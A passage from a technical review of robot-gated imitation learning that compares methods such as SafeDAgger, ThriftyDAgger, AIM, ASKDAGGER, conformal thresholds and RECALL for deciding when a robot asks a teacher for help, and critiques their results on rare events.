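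Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator. The teacher was a hand-written program with access to the position and speed of every car, while the learner received only a camera image. After the initial training, the learner received 70,000 more labelled images over three rounds. Plain DAgger received the same number, drawn at random from a much larger collection. The SafeDAgger policy improved much faster and drove the test tracks perfectly after the third round. Because both methods used the same number of labels, this is good evidence that choosing which images to label helped. Even the initial policy drove perfectly when it could hand over to the teacher, which drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

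The trigger can fail because the gap between the robot's and the teacher's actions is a poor measure of danger. *ThriftyDAgger* points out that a large gap may be harmless while a gripper moves through free space, but a small one can ruin a grasp. A single threshold is then too strict in free space and too lax during the grasp. The predictor also learns only from states in which the teacher has acted, so it has little relevant data when something new happens. In Zhang and Cho's sample images, the predictor seems to respond to other cars and sharp bends, which are common difficulties.

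Control can also pass back and forth every few steps if the predicted gap hovers around the threshold. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reduced this by using two thresholds. The robot calls the teacher when the predicted gap passes the upper one, and resumes only when the real gap, which it can measure while the teacher is acting, falls below the lower one. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the teacher's actions, which spreads the recordings over more states. On three simulated control tasks, it averaged 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. On a physical robot handling fabric, Hoque and colleagues report 60% fewer switches and a 60% higher success rate.

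### Disagreement within an ensemble

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, estimate novelty by training several networks to do the same task. Near the recorded states, the networks have all learned roughly the same answer. Far from them, the data no longer hold the answers together. With K networks and an action that has d components, a common form of the measure is

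Novelty(s) = (1/d) · Σⱼ Var(a₁ⱼ(s), …, a_Kⱼ(s)),

where aₖⱼ(s) is component j of the action that network k proposes. Suppose five networks propose sideways movements of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 cm. The variance is 0.004. If they propose −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1 cm, it is 0.8, or 200 times as large.

EnsembleDAgger used this variance to decide whether the robot or the teacher acts, but the teacher still labelled every step. The robot could act only if the variance was below one threshold and the gap between its action and the teacher's was below another. Later work used the variance to decide when to ask because, unlike the gap, the robot can compute it without an answer from the teacher.

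Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, whose state is only two numbers and can be plotted on a map. Both conditions let the robot act in an equally large area of the map. The variance condition let it act around states that the teacher had labelled, while the gap condition let it act in scattered patches, some of them dangerous, where its action matched the teacher's by chance. They then trained a simulated running robot, repeating each setting 100 times. For the same loss in the joint score of robot and teacher, the variance condition produced a better policy.

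Novelty also differs from danger, as Menda and colleagues acknowledge. Some tasks have bottleneck states, in which even a good teacher must often pass close to failure. Every demonstration of threading a ring over a peg, for example, includes such a state, so the networks' predictions may vary little there, yet a slight error can still ruin the attempt. Conversely, a new tablecloth might raise the variance without making the task harder. Menda and colleagues provide no method for choosing the thresholds either.

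### How ThriftyDAgger combines novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, adds an estimate of the chance of failure, and sets its thresholds from a budget that the user chooses. Its estimate of success is a learned function Q(s, a), the discounted probability that the robot reaches the goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. The network learns it from pairs of successive states, with the target

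- 1, if the present state is already a goal state;
- γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) otherwise, where s′ is the next state and π the robot's policy.

Success thus spreads backwards from the goal, one step at a time. The discount γ is 0.9999, so even over 175 steps it reduces the value by less than 2%, and Q is close to a plain probability of success. Risk is then

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

A ring wedged against the side of the peg can have low novelty but high risk, because the robot has often been stuck there. The whole procedure runs as follows:

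1. The teacher records demonstrations, and the system trains five networks on random resamples of them.
2. The robot makes some attempts alone, which supply data for the first estimate of Q.
3. During training, the robot calls the teacher if novelty exceeds a threshold δ_h or risk exceeds a threshold β_h.
4. The teacher keeps control until the gap between the two actions is below δ_r and the risk is also below β_r.
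5. After each episode, the system retrains the policy on the teacher's steps, updates Q with data from both, and recomputes the thresholds for calling.

The user supplies a number α, the desired share of steps at which the robot calls. The system sets δ_h at the (1 − α) quantile of novelty over the states the robot has visited, so that a share α of those states exceed it. It sets β_h in the same way for risk. The thresholds for returning control are δ_r, the average gap in the states the teacher has visited, and β_r, the median risk. Because β_r is far below β_h, the teacher usually keeps control for some time. Using quantiles makes the method less sensitive to errors in Q, because Q need only rank risky states above safe ones.

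With α = 0.01, 1% of past states exceed the novelty threshold and 1% exceed the risk threshold. At these rates, a 200-step episode has about 4 flagged steps if no state exceeds both thresholds, and about 2 if the same states exceed both. The robot usually makes fewer calls than this, because several flagged steps in a row lead to only one intervention. The thresholds are set from past states, so they do not limit future calls. In a building unlike any the robot has seen, most steps might exceed a threshold.

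A threshold set at a fixed quantile also keeps the robot asking for help when nothing is wrong, because even a flawless policy has a most unfamiliar 1% of past states. If a tenth of the states lead to failure, the risk threshold still flags only the riskiest 1%.

For rare events, the budget is also much larger than it looks. If the 1-in-2,000 event lasts 10 steps, then over 2,000 episodes of 200 steps, the two thresholds flag up to 8,000 steps, of which at most 10 concern the event. If the teacher accepts only one call per 100 episodes, α must be about 1 in 20,000 or less. Estimating such an extreme quantile takes far more than the 10,000 steps of a training run in the simulated tests.

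The risk estimate is unlikely to help much with a new event, because Q can learn that a state leads to failure only if its training data includes similar states. *ThriftyDAgger* therefore relies on novelty where the robot has no relevant experience.

### ThriftyDAgger's results on pegs and cables

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to grasp a ring and put it over a peg. A person teleoperated the arm with a keyboard, first for 30 demonstrations and then whenever a method called for help during 10,000 further steps. One comparison method, HG-DAgger, is human-gated, meaning that the person decides when to take over. Behaviour cloning received 15 extra demonstrations instead of interventions. In the table, the teacher's steps are the published totals minus the 2,687 steps of the initial demonstrations.

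| Method | Interventions | Teacher's steps out of 10,000 | Success alone | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24 of 100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
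| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, with fewer interventions than HG-DAgger. But its interventions lasted 49 steps on average, compared with about 14 for HG-DAgger and 5 for SafeDAgger. Although α was set to limit calls to 1% of steps, the teacher was in control for 42% of the training, because α doesn't limit how long the teacher stays. Whether fewer but longer interventions are better depends on how burdensome a switch is compared with a minute of steering. A later section covers this question and the paper's study of ten people.

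ThriftyDAgger's lead may come partly from having more data, since it got 2.4 times as many new examples from the teacher as HG-DAgger. The amount of data can't explain everything, because the version without novelty had 50% more new examples than HG-DAgger and did worse. A fairer test would have given every method the same number of new examples.

In the last column, LazyDAgger still failed in 9 of 20 attempts even though a person was ready to help. Its trigger must often have failed to request help when it would have mattered, or returned control to the robot too soon.

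In a second simulation, the robot had to stack one block on another. ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 52 of 100 attempts, so it no longer had an advantage over HG-DAgger, which relies on a watching teacher and succeeded in 56. ThriftyDAgger's successes fell to 8 when it didn't use novelty to decide when to ask, and to 31 when it didn't use risk.

In the physical test, a surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only small camera images. The teacher gave 25 demonstrations, and 1,500 steps of training followed. Working alone, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, 10 with HG-DAgger, and none with behaviour cloning, which got no extra data this time. The robot asked for help 27 times with ThriftyDAgger, and the teacher intervened 31 times with HG-DAgger. With help available, both methods completed all 15 attempts. The gain over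 behaviour cloning is clear, but the difference of two successes between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger is well within chance. Fifteen successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18%.

### Learning when the teacher would step in

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) begins with an example from the driving simulator MetaDrive in which novelty, measured by ensemble variance, was a poor guide to when the robot should ask for help. When a car ahead suddenly turned right, the expert considered an intervention necessary, but the variance stayed below the threshold for requesting one. At another point, the variance exceeded the threshold and the robot asked for help on a bend it could already handle.

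The proposed remedy, AIM, learns a score for how likely the teacher would be to step in. The teacher first watches one or two runs and intervenes when necessary. A network then learns a score Qᴵ(s, a), unrelated to ThriftyDAgger's estimate of success, by minimising the sum of

- (Qᴵ(s, a_h) + 1)², which pulls the score of the teacher's action a_h towards −1;
- (Qᴵ(s, a_r) − 1)², which pulls the score of the robot's action a_r towards +1, but only if the two actions differ by more than a tolerance;
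- (Qᴵ(s, a) − 0.99 · max Qᴵ(s′, a′))², which links each score to the highest score available in the next state s′.

The last part lets the robot ask for help before it makes a mistake, because trouble a few steps ahead raises the current score. The other two parts make the score follow the robot's progress. If the robot keeps making an error in a familiar state, the score stays high, whereas ensemble variance would probably fall. Once the robot acts like the teacher, nothing pulls the score towards +1 any more.

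The threshold is again a quantile. The robot asks when the score exceeds the cutoff for the top 5% of its own past states, scored under its current policy. Someone still has to choose the 5%, and 5% of past states exceed the threshold even if the policy is perfect. But the robot can ask less often over time if its new states score lower than its old ones, as happened in a demonstration on a simple road. After 2,000 training steps, AIM asked only near traffic cones and a roadblock. After 4,000 steps, AIM no longer asked at all, while ThriftyDAgger still asked near both obstacles.

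The main experiments used MetaDrive and MiniGrid, a grid world where the learner must go through doors to reach a goal. The teacher was a trained neural network. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the teacher's attention. Proxy value propagation (PVP) is another human-gated method.

| Method | MetaDrive: teacher's steps / all steps | MetaDrive: success | MiniGrid: teacher's steps / all steps | MiniGrid: success |
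|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | – | 84% | – | 78% |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 / 2,000 | 33% | 2,000 / 2,000 | 1% |
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 900 / 2,000 | 61% | 200 / 2,000 | 20% |
| PVP (human-gated) | 400 / 2,000 | 62% | 200 / 2,000 | 34% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 / 3,600 | 60% | 2,000 / 5,600 | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 / 9,500 | 58% | 2,000 / 7,400 | 42% |
| AIM | 1,900 / 7,700 | 82% | 400 / 4,400 | 63% |

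AIM did clearly better than the other robot-gated methods with the same number of teacher steps or fewer. Removing the link to the next state reduced its success rate in MetaDrive to 57%, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's, so looking ahead seems essential to AIM's lead.

How AIM compares with human gating depends on whether one counts the steps a teacher watches or the steps a teacher steers. A teacher who decides when to step in has to watch every step, so HG-DAgger and PVP used up their budgets after 2,000 steps of driving, while AIM continued for 7,700. In MetaDrive, however, the teacher steered for more steps under AIM than under either of them. The result supports robot gating if the teacher's attention is the scarce resource, but it does not show that AIM picks better moments than a watching teacher. In a separate test, new policies that learned only from the examples AIM had requested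 succeeded about as often as policies that learned from PVP's examples, so AIM's choices seem about as informative as the watching teacher's.

### Showing the teacher a plan and aiming for a miss rate

When the methods above call for help, they hand over control and make no use of what the robot was about to do. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, have the robot show its plan when it asks. This suits robots that choose among ready-made skills, such as picking at one point and placing at another, because a person can judge such a plan from a picture. The teacher can respond in three ways:

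- Approve the plan, which the robot then carries out and stores as a demonstration.
- Reject it and mark the right action.
- Reject it, but also name a command for which it would have been right. If the robot was told to pack a cup and planned to pick up a hammer, the plan becomes an example of picking up a hammer.

The third response, renaming the plan, can produce examples that nobody requested in little extra time. In one assembly task on a physical arm, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds, marking an action 7.0 and renaming a plan 7.5. When Luijkx and colleagues included scene resets, computation and arm movement, an approved example took about 37 seconds, a marked one 40 and a renamed one only 8, because the robot does not carry out the renamed plan. These times are approximate and come from one 45-minute video.

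The answers also reveal how often the robot is wrong at each level of uncertainty, and ASKDAGGER uses this to set its threshold. The user can choose a target for sensitivity, which is the share of the robot's bad plans about which it asks. There are similar settings for specificity, the share of good plans that it carries out without asking, and for the overall success rate. For sensitivity, the system proceeds as follows:

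1. It takes a window of recent decisions and adjusts the older uncertainty values for the general decline as the policy learns.
2. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of a bad plan from the uncertainty.
3. For decisions about which the robot did not ask, it draws a made-up verdict from that curve.
4. It finds the threshold that would have met the target, repeats the draw several times, and takes the median.

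The robot also asks at random with probability p, even when its uncertainty is low. Without these random questions, the system would get no answers about decisions where the robot seemed sure. If the threshold alone catches a share x of the bad plans, the expected sensitivity is x + p(1 − x). To reach a target sensitivity of 90% with p = 20%, the threshold has to catch only 87.5% of the bad plans.

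Luijkx and colleagues tested the tracking on handwritten digits, where the learner asks for the correct digit. For a target of 90%, the measured sensitivity was 89.9%. Without the made-up verdicts it was 62.8%, because nearly all the answers came from uncertain cases and the threshold ended up too high. To reach the 90% target, the learner also asked about roughly 45% of the images it had classified correctly (calculated from the published figures).

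They then trained agents on simulated tasks such as packing objects into a box, with a target of 90% and ten agents per setting. ASKDAGGER did as well as or better than its competitors, and the teacher had to mark an action clearly less often. Its main advantage was on objects that no training command had named. Some training scenes included these objects as distractors, so renamed plans could supply examples of them. If all three kinds of response take equal effort, ASKDAGGER required the most teaching effort on the ordinary tasks, and only its better results on unnamed objects could justify that effort.

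This comparison also used a substitute for ThriftyDAgger. The substitute had no learned estimate of success, and calculated risk as one minus the highest score that the policy gave to any point in the image. The result is therefore weak evidence about ThriftyDAgger as originally published.

When retraining the policy, ASKDAGGER also samples recent mistakes most often, especially those the policy made with low uncertainty. In a series of increasingly different tasks, this sampling had little effect at first but clearly helped after the largest change. It could help a robot learn from a rare failure that the teacher has just corrected.

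Random questions could also catch the fifth occurrence, which the robot missed in the earlier example. If the robot asked about a random 20% of episodes, it would have a 20% chance of asking about that one, but this would add about 2,000 questions over 10,000 episodes. The sensitivity target gives less protection, because if slips of transparent cups make up 1% of all bad plans, the robot can miss every one of them and still reach 90%. The fitted curve would not help either if the robot is usually confident when it makes this mistake. Conformal thresholds, covered in a later section, come with a statistical guarantee but have a similar problem with averages.

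### What a simulated teacher can and cannot test

Programs are convenient teachers for comparing triggers. They can supply 70,000 labels or be used for 100 repetitions of an experiment, and every method gets the same teacher. They can also provide the right action at steps where the robot did not ask, so researchers can count missed calls without an audit.

But a simulated teacher can also make a method look better than it would be with people. The neural teacher in the AIM experiments stepped in whenever its action differed from the robot's by more than a tolerance. AIM learns its score under the same assumption about the teacher, so the experiments were unlikely to reveal a problem with that assumption. People may step in because they are nervous, or wait to see whether the robot recovers, and the paper acknowledges that it includes no experiments with people. In the packing tasks, the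 simulated teacher judged each plan by carrying it out and then resetting the scene, whereas a person has to predict the outcome from a picture.

Even the human teacher in ThriftyDAgger's simulated tests had an easier job than a real operator, because the simulator paused until the next key press. So none of the simulated tests can show whether a person would understand the scene in time to help.

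A simulated teacher can also be a poor guide to rare situations. The network used as the teacher in MetaDrive failed on 16% of its own test drives. If those failures are concentrated in unusual traffic, the robot will collect bad examples there even if it asks for help at exactly the right moment.

The published results for SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger, ThriftyDAgger, AIM and ASKDAGGER include no separate figure for rare events. AIM comes closest by reporting errors in "safety-critical" states, where its errors fell faster than those of EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger. But it defines these states by the size of the teacher's steering and acceleration commands, so they include ordinary sharp bends and firm acceleration on an empty road. ThriftyDAgger's bottlenecks occur in every successful episode, so they are not rare. ASKDAGGER's unnamed objects represent a gap in the commands, but its tests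 do not involve a sudden event or a recovery.

The evaluations were also too short to be likely to include rare events. SafeDAgger's test covered at most nine laps per condition. In AIM's test, five trained policies drove 50 routes each. An event that occurs once in 2,000 drives would have had a 12% chance of appearing in those 250 drives.

Simulation would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could have a car ahead swerve in one of every 200 training drives and record how often each method asks in time, then make the car swerve in all 300 test drives. A policy that did not fail in any of the 300 would have a failure rate below about 1% for that event, at least in the simulator.

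## Experiments with large pretrained robot models

Most methods tested in simulation used several copies of the policy or an extra network that predicted failure. Training five copies of a small network takes little compute, but a VLA can have billions of parameters, and few teams would have the compute to train five just to measure novelty. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the probabilities that a single large model already computes when it chooses an action.

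### Warning signs in a model's own probabilities

Some VLAs generate movement much as a language model generates text. π0-FAST, for example, takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. It then picks a string of tokens one at a time, each from a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary, and decodes the string into a short burst of arm movement. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, compute four numbers for every token:

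- the entropy of the distribution, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely;
- the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability, which is high when even the best token was a weak favourite;
- an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, meaning real ambiguity in the situation, as when two grips would work equally well;
- an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, meaning gaps in what the model has learned.

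The last two use the model's raw scores, because probabilities always add up to 1 and so don't show how much evidence supports them. Epistemic uncertainty is K / Σ(αₖ + 1), where αₖ is the raw score of the k-th of the K best tokens. Two tokens are equally likely whether they both score 1 or both score 100, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0.5 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second.

A small neural network reads these numbers in order and outputs a score for whether the robot needs help at that step. Karli and colleagues trained it in two ways. For strong labels, an annotator marks every step at which the proposed action does not advance the task. Weak labels record only whether the whole episode succeeded, which is far less work. Training then combines the step scores ℓₜ into one score for the episode,

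(1/λ) · log Σₜ exp(λ · ℓₜ).

With λ = 6, the result depends mostly on the highest step scores, so one high-scoring step can be enough to predict failure. The weak labels mark every successful episode as needing no help, which is wrong if the robot nearly dropped the cup and succeeded by luck.

In the main test, a physical robot arm made 160 attempts at four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as putting corn in a pot. With strong labels, the detector flagged 78% of the steps that the annotator had marked, and 80% of its flags were right. With weak labels, 85% of its flags were right, but it found only 19% of the marked steps. Its first flag in failed attempts also came later, at about step 8 on average, compared with step 6 with strong labels.

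These figures depend on how often the robot needs help. Roughly 27% of the steps in this test needed help, and the strongly trained detector wrongly flagged about 7% of the others (calculated from the published averages). If one step in 1,000 needed help and the detector had the same error rates, about 99% of its flags would be false alarms.

All the detectors did worse in a further 469 attempts with moved or unfamiliar objects. More encouragingly, a detector trained on the physical kitchen did almost as well in the LIBERO simulator as one trained there. Karli and colleagues ran this comparison on a separately fine-tuned copy of π0-FAST. They evaluated only the flags, without having a teacher answer them or training a policy on the answers.

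### Setting the threshold from held-out cases

A score still needs a cutoff. Conformal prediction is a way to set one from held-out cases so that the error rate stays below a chosen level. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to a language model that plans a robot's next step in words. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. Their system, KnowNo, does the following:

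1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives a probability to each letter.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

To set the threshold, the team collects N scenes and marks the right option in each. A scene's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. For an error rate of ε, the system sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. With 400 scenes and ε = 5%, this is the 381st. The threshold is 1 minus that score, so a score of 0.85 gives a threshold of 0.15. The robot then asks for help when the plastic bowl gets 62% and the metal one 30%, because both are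 above the threshold, but acts when they get 93% and 4%.

If a new scene comes from the same source as the 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The probability that it is among the lowest 381 is therefore 381/401, or just over 95%, and whenever it is, the right option is on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the lists are then longer and the robot asks more questions. For plans with several steps, KnowNo applies the same method to the lowest probability that the right options received at any step. Ren and colleagues report that the robot needed 10–24% less help than with competing methods.

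The guarantee holds only if new scenes resemble the held-out ones and the person answers correctly. It covers the choice of plan but not its execution, so a robot that chooses the right bowl and then drops it has not violated the guarantee.

Limiting how often a robot fails to ask for help does not limit how often it asks unnecessarily. Karli and colleagues set conformal thresholds on π0-FAST's entropy so that the robot would miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. It missed 18%, but it asked for help at roughly 69% of all steps (again calculated from the averages), and only 32% of those requests were justified. Entropy on its own was poor at distinguishing steps that needed help from those that didn't, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

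### Why an average guarantee can miss every rare case

Suppose a robot with a 95% guarantee meets 1,000 scenes, of which 10 involve a rare situation. The guarantee allows 50 errors on average, so the robot can get all 10 rare scenes wrong and still meet its target if it makes no more than 40 errors in the 990 ordinary scenes. With 40 such errors, the team would see about 96% success on ordinary scenes and 95% overall, and neither number would look alarming.

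The held-out scenes do little to prevent this. At the same rate, 400 of them would include about four rare ones. Up to 19 scenes can score worse than the threshold, and all four rare ones may be among them. For the 1-in-2,000 event used earlier, there is an 82% chance that the 400 scenes contain no examples. Errors are most harmful when the model assigns high confidence to a single wrong option, because the robot then acts without asking.

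A team could set a separate threshold for the rare situation. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 held-out examples, because with fewer, the formula above gives a position past the end of the list. Collecting 19 examples of a 1-in-2,000 event takes 38,000 episodes on average. The robot would also have to recognise the situation to apply the right threshold, and if it could do that reliably, it could ask every time instead.

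### Teachers who change how they work

A fixed threshold also fails if the teacher starts doing the task differently, because the held-out cases then describe the old way. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, propose ConformalDAgger, which adjusts its estimate of uncertainty while the robot works. The robot puts an interval around each action it plans, and asks for help when the interval is wider than a set limit. Whenever the teacher supplies an action, the width q changes by

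(γ / p) · (err − α),

where err is 1 if the teacher's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the desired share of misses, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of getting feedback at that moment.

With α = 10%, γ = 1 mm and constant feedback, a miss widens the interval by 0.9 mm and a hit narrows it by 0.1 mm. These changes balance when one action in ten is a miss. If feedback arrives only a tenth of the time, each change is ten times as large to compensate for the missing feedback. Zhao and colleagues prove that the share of misses approaches α over time, whatever sequence of situations the robot encounters. They acknowledge that real robots don't run indefinitely, as the guarantee assumes.

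The experiments with ConformalDAgger used a simulated reaching task and a physical arm that wiped a line off a surface with a sponge. The arm ran a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, rather than a vision-language-action model (VLA). The teacher first demonstrated a straight path and later switched to a zigzag. After the switch, ConformalDAgger asked for help more often than EnsembleDAgger and learned the new motion faster. EnsembleDAgger relies on disagreement among its networks to decide when to ask, and networks that have all learned the straight path tend to agree on it.

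The method suits lasting changes better than rare events. The interval has the same width in every state, so a surprise at one latched drawer widens it everywhere, and the robot is more cautious in all states until the interval shrinks again. If the next latched drawer turns up months later, the robot may be no more likely to ask than it was the first time. If it does not ask, it learns of its mistake only if the teacher happens to step in.

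### Demonstrations from uncertain states

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) tested whether answers to a VLA's requests for help make better training data than ordinary demonstrations. They started with a π0-FAST policy trained on LIBERO and evaluated it on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks. The policy succeeded in 59.8% of attempts overall but only 32.0% on the five weakest tasks, which they chose for further data collection.

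The policy attempted these tasks while the INSIGHT detector, trained with strong labels from the physical kitchen, looked for steps where the policy needed help. Karli and Fitzgerald then reset the simulator to the first flagged state of each attempt, and an expert demonstrated the rest of the task. For comparison, they collected the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks from the normal starting position, which they call passive collection. In both cases, they retrained the policy on the new demonstrations mixed with all the old data, and ran each saved version of the policy 500 times, 50 times per task.

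| Training data | All 10 tasks | 5 targeted tasks | 5 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| Original data and passive demonstrations | 60.2% | 33.2% | 87.2% |
| Original data and demonstrations from the first uncertain state | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |
| Original data and demonstrations from all uncertain states | 68.4% | 48.4% | 88.4% |

Demonstrations from uncertain states raised overall success by more than 12 percentage points, while passively collected demonstrations made almost no difference. A second comparison, using a detector trained on weak labels from LIBERO, gave a similar result. Success was 70.8% with demonstrations from uncertain states and 61.6% with passive collection.

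The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests, because the figures are for each run's best checkpoint (a version of the policy saved during training). Karli and Fitzgerald tested 20 checkpoints for the first-uncertain-state run but only 7 for the passive one, so the first had more chances of a lucky result. They also chose the best checkpoint using the same 500 attempts from which they calculated its reported score. At the seven stages of training where they tested both runs, the first-uncertain-state run averaged 64.8% and the passive run 57.1%, a gap of about 8 percentage points instead of 12. At one of those stages, the two policies tied at 55.4%.

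The gain was also uneven. At the best checkpoints, the policy trained on uncertain states had 40 more successes than the passive one in 250 attempts at the targeted tasks, and 24 of the 40 came from a single task. The gain also depended on how the data were scaled. A VLA needs its measurements and movements on a standard scale, and Karli and Fitzgerald recalculated this scale for each new dataset. When they kept the old scale, the best scores were nearly the same, at 61.6% for uncertain states and 60.6% for passive collection. They suggest that the old scale holds the policy close to its earlier behaviour. A team that reuses its old scaling could therefore collect well-chosen demonstrations and see hardly any benefit.

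Asking at every uncertain state was no better than asking only at the first. The difference between 72.4% and 68.4% could be due to chance, and the run that asked at every uncertain state had only four tested checkpoints. One question may be enough because the demonstration continues to the end of the task, so it also covers the states that the robot would have asked about later. Answering one question per attempt is also much less work for the teacher than answering five.

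These experiments needed a simulator that could return to any moment of an attempt. On a physical robot, the teacher would have to take over immediately or rebuild the scene by hand. The policy also failed at the targeted tasks about two times in three, so the results provide little evidence about a problem that arises once in 2,000 attempts.

### Forgetting and replay

Retraining a large model on all the data takes a lot of compute, so it would be convenient to train only on the new demonstrations. Karli and Fitzgerald tried this with the demonstrations from first uncertain states. Overall success fell to 28.4% at the best checkpoint, and success on the targeted tasks fell to 0.4%, or one attempt in 250.

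This is an example of catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores all its skills in the same parameters, and training changes them to reduce errors on the current data. If those data contain no examples of an old skill, the changes can destroy it. Demonstrations from uncertain states are especially risky because they cover such a narrow range. Many of them start halfway through a task, so the policy got practice at finishing tasks but little at starting them. This may explain why it lost even the tasks the demonstrations came from.

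The most successful remedy was replay, which mixes old data into the new training set. Karli and Fitzgerald compared it with two ways of limiting how far the parameters can move. One was a learning rate about a thousandth of the usual peak, so that each update is tiny. The other was elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training loss,

λ · Σⱼ Fⱼ · (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)²,

where θ₀ⱼ is the old value of parameter j, θⱼ is its new value, and Fⱼ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it. Important parameters thus become expensive to change.

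| Method, with demonstrations from first uncertain states | All 10 tasks | 5 targeted tasks | 5 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| New data only, very low learning rate | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| New data only, low learning rate and elastic weight consolidation | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| Replay of old data for the 5 targeted tasks | 63.2% | 42.8% | 83.6% |
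| Replay of old data for all 10 tasks | 68.6% | 47.2% | 90.0% |
| Replay of all old data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Small updates and penalties preserved the old skills, but the policy learned almost nothing new. Replay let the policy learn new skills while keeping the old ones, provided that it covered every skill worth keeping. When Karli and Fitzgerald replayed only the five targeted tasks, the best checkpoint came early, and success on the other tasks fell from 86% near the start of training to 20% near the end.

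Forgetting is a serious concern when a robot learns rare behaviours one at a time. A recovery it learned last year may have only a handful of examples in the replayed data, and a standard test would rarely check it, so the robot could lose the skill without anyone noticing.

### Operators who choose when to correct

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has taken a different course with its VLA π*0.6. A trained operator watches the robot and takes over when it makes a mistake, so the method is human-gated, and the robot also learns from attempts in which nobody intervened. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*0.6*, describe the training as follows:

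1. Demonstrations of the task give the robot a first policy.
2. The robot works at the task. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an operator makes corrections.
3. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. If an action improves the outlook by more than a set amount, the system labels it positive, and otherwise negative.
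4. The VLA trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its text input. At work, it always receives the label "positive", which steers it towards the better actions.

The operator's corrections always get a positive label, whatever the second model predicts. Amin and colleagues admit that operators do not always act optimally, and a later section covers how often corrections are wrong.

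The tests involved two-armed physical robots and tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. The final policy more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version that had learned only from demonstrations. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. For box assembly, each round of training used 600 attempts without an operator and 360 with one. If each of the 360 took the full ten minutes that the evaluation allowed, operators watched for 60 hours per round. The tests didn't include a robot that asks for help, so they don't measure how many of those hours a good trigger would have saved.

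Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), an earlier account for general readers, argues against relying on corrections alone because people can spot and fix an obvious mistake but are less good at judging when to step in or at improving the fine details of a movement. When Amin and colleagues left out the robot's own attempts, the policy did worse on T-shirts and shorts.

One experiment removed a specific mistake without any corrections. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, and every attempt began with the shirt in a position that the earlier policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. It got this practice because someone set up the difficult position 1,200 times. If that position came up by chance once in 2,000 attempts, the robot would need about 2.4 million attempts to get the same practice. The robot must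 also sometimes find a good solution by chance, and Amin and colleagues call their approach to exploration naive. A person still has to provide any recovery that the policy never tries.

### A general-purpose model as the demonstrator

If human time is the main constraint, another option is to have a model provide the demonstrations. *CAPEX* (Aarya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to control a robot directly, and keeps the successful attempts as demonstrations for training a smaller policy. OpenAI supported the work with credits for its models.

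Their method also has a rule for when the robot should ask, but it asks the model, Astra, rather than a person. Astra uses images of the scene to propose a series of target positions for the robot's hand and estimates the probability that the hand will reach each one. The robot follows this plan until the probability for the next position falls below 50%, then sends Astra new images and gets a new plan.

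Astra's own probabilities were almost useless for this purpose. They averaged 94% and were never below 50%, but the hand reached only 70% of the positions. CAPEX therefore corrects the probabilities using a simple statistical model fitted to the outcomes of earlier attempts. This reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success rates from 24 to 5 percentage points. The correction requires no human labels, because the robot's controller registers whether the hand arrived.

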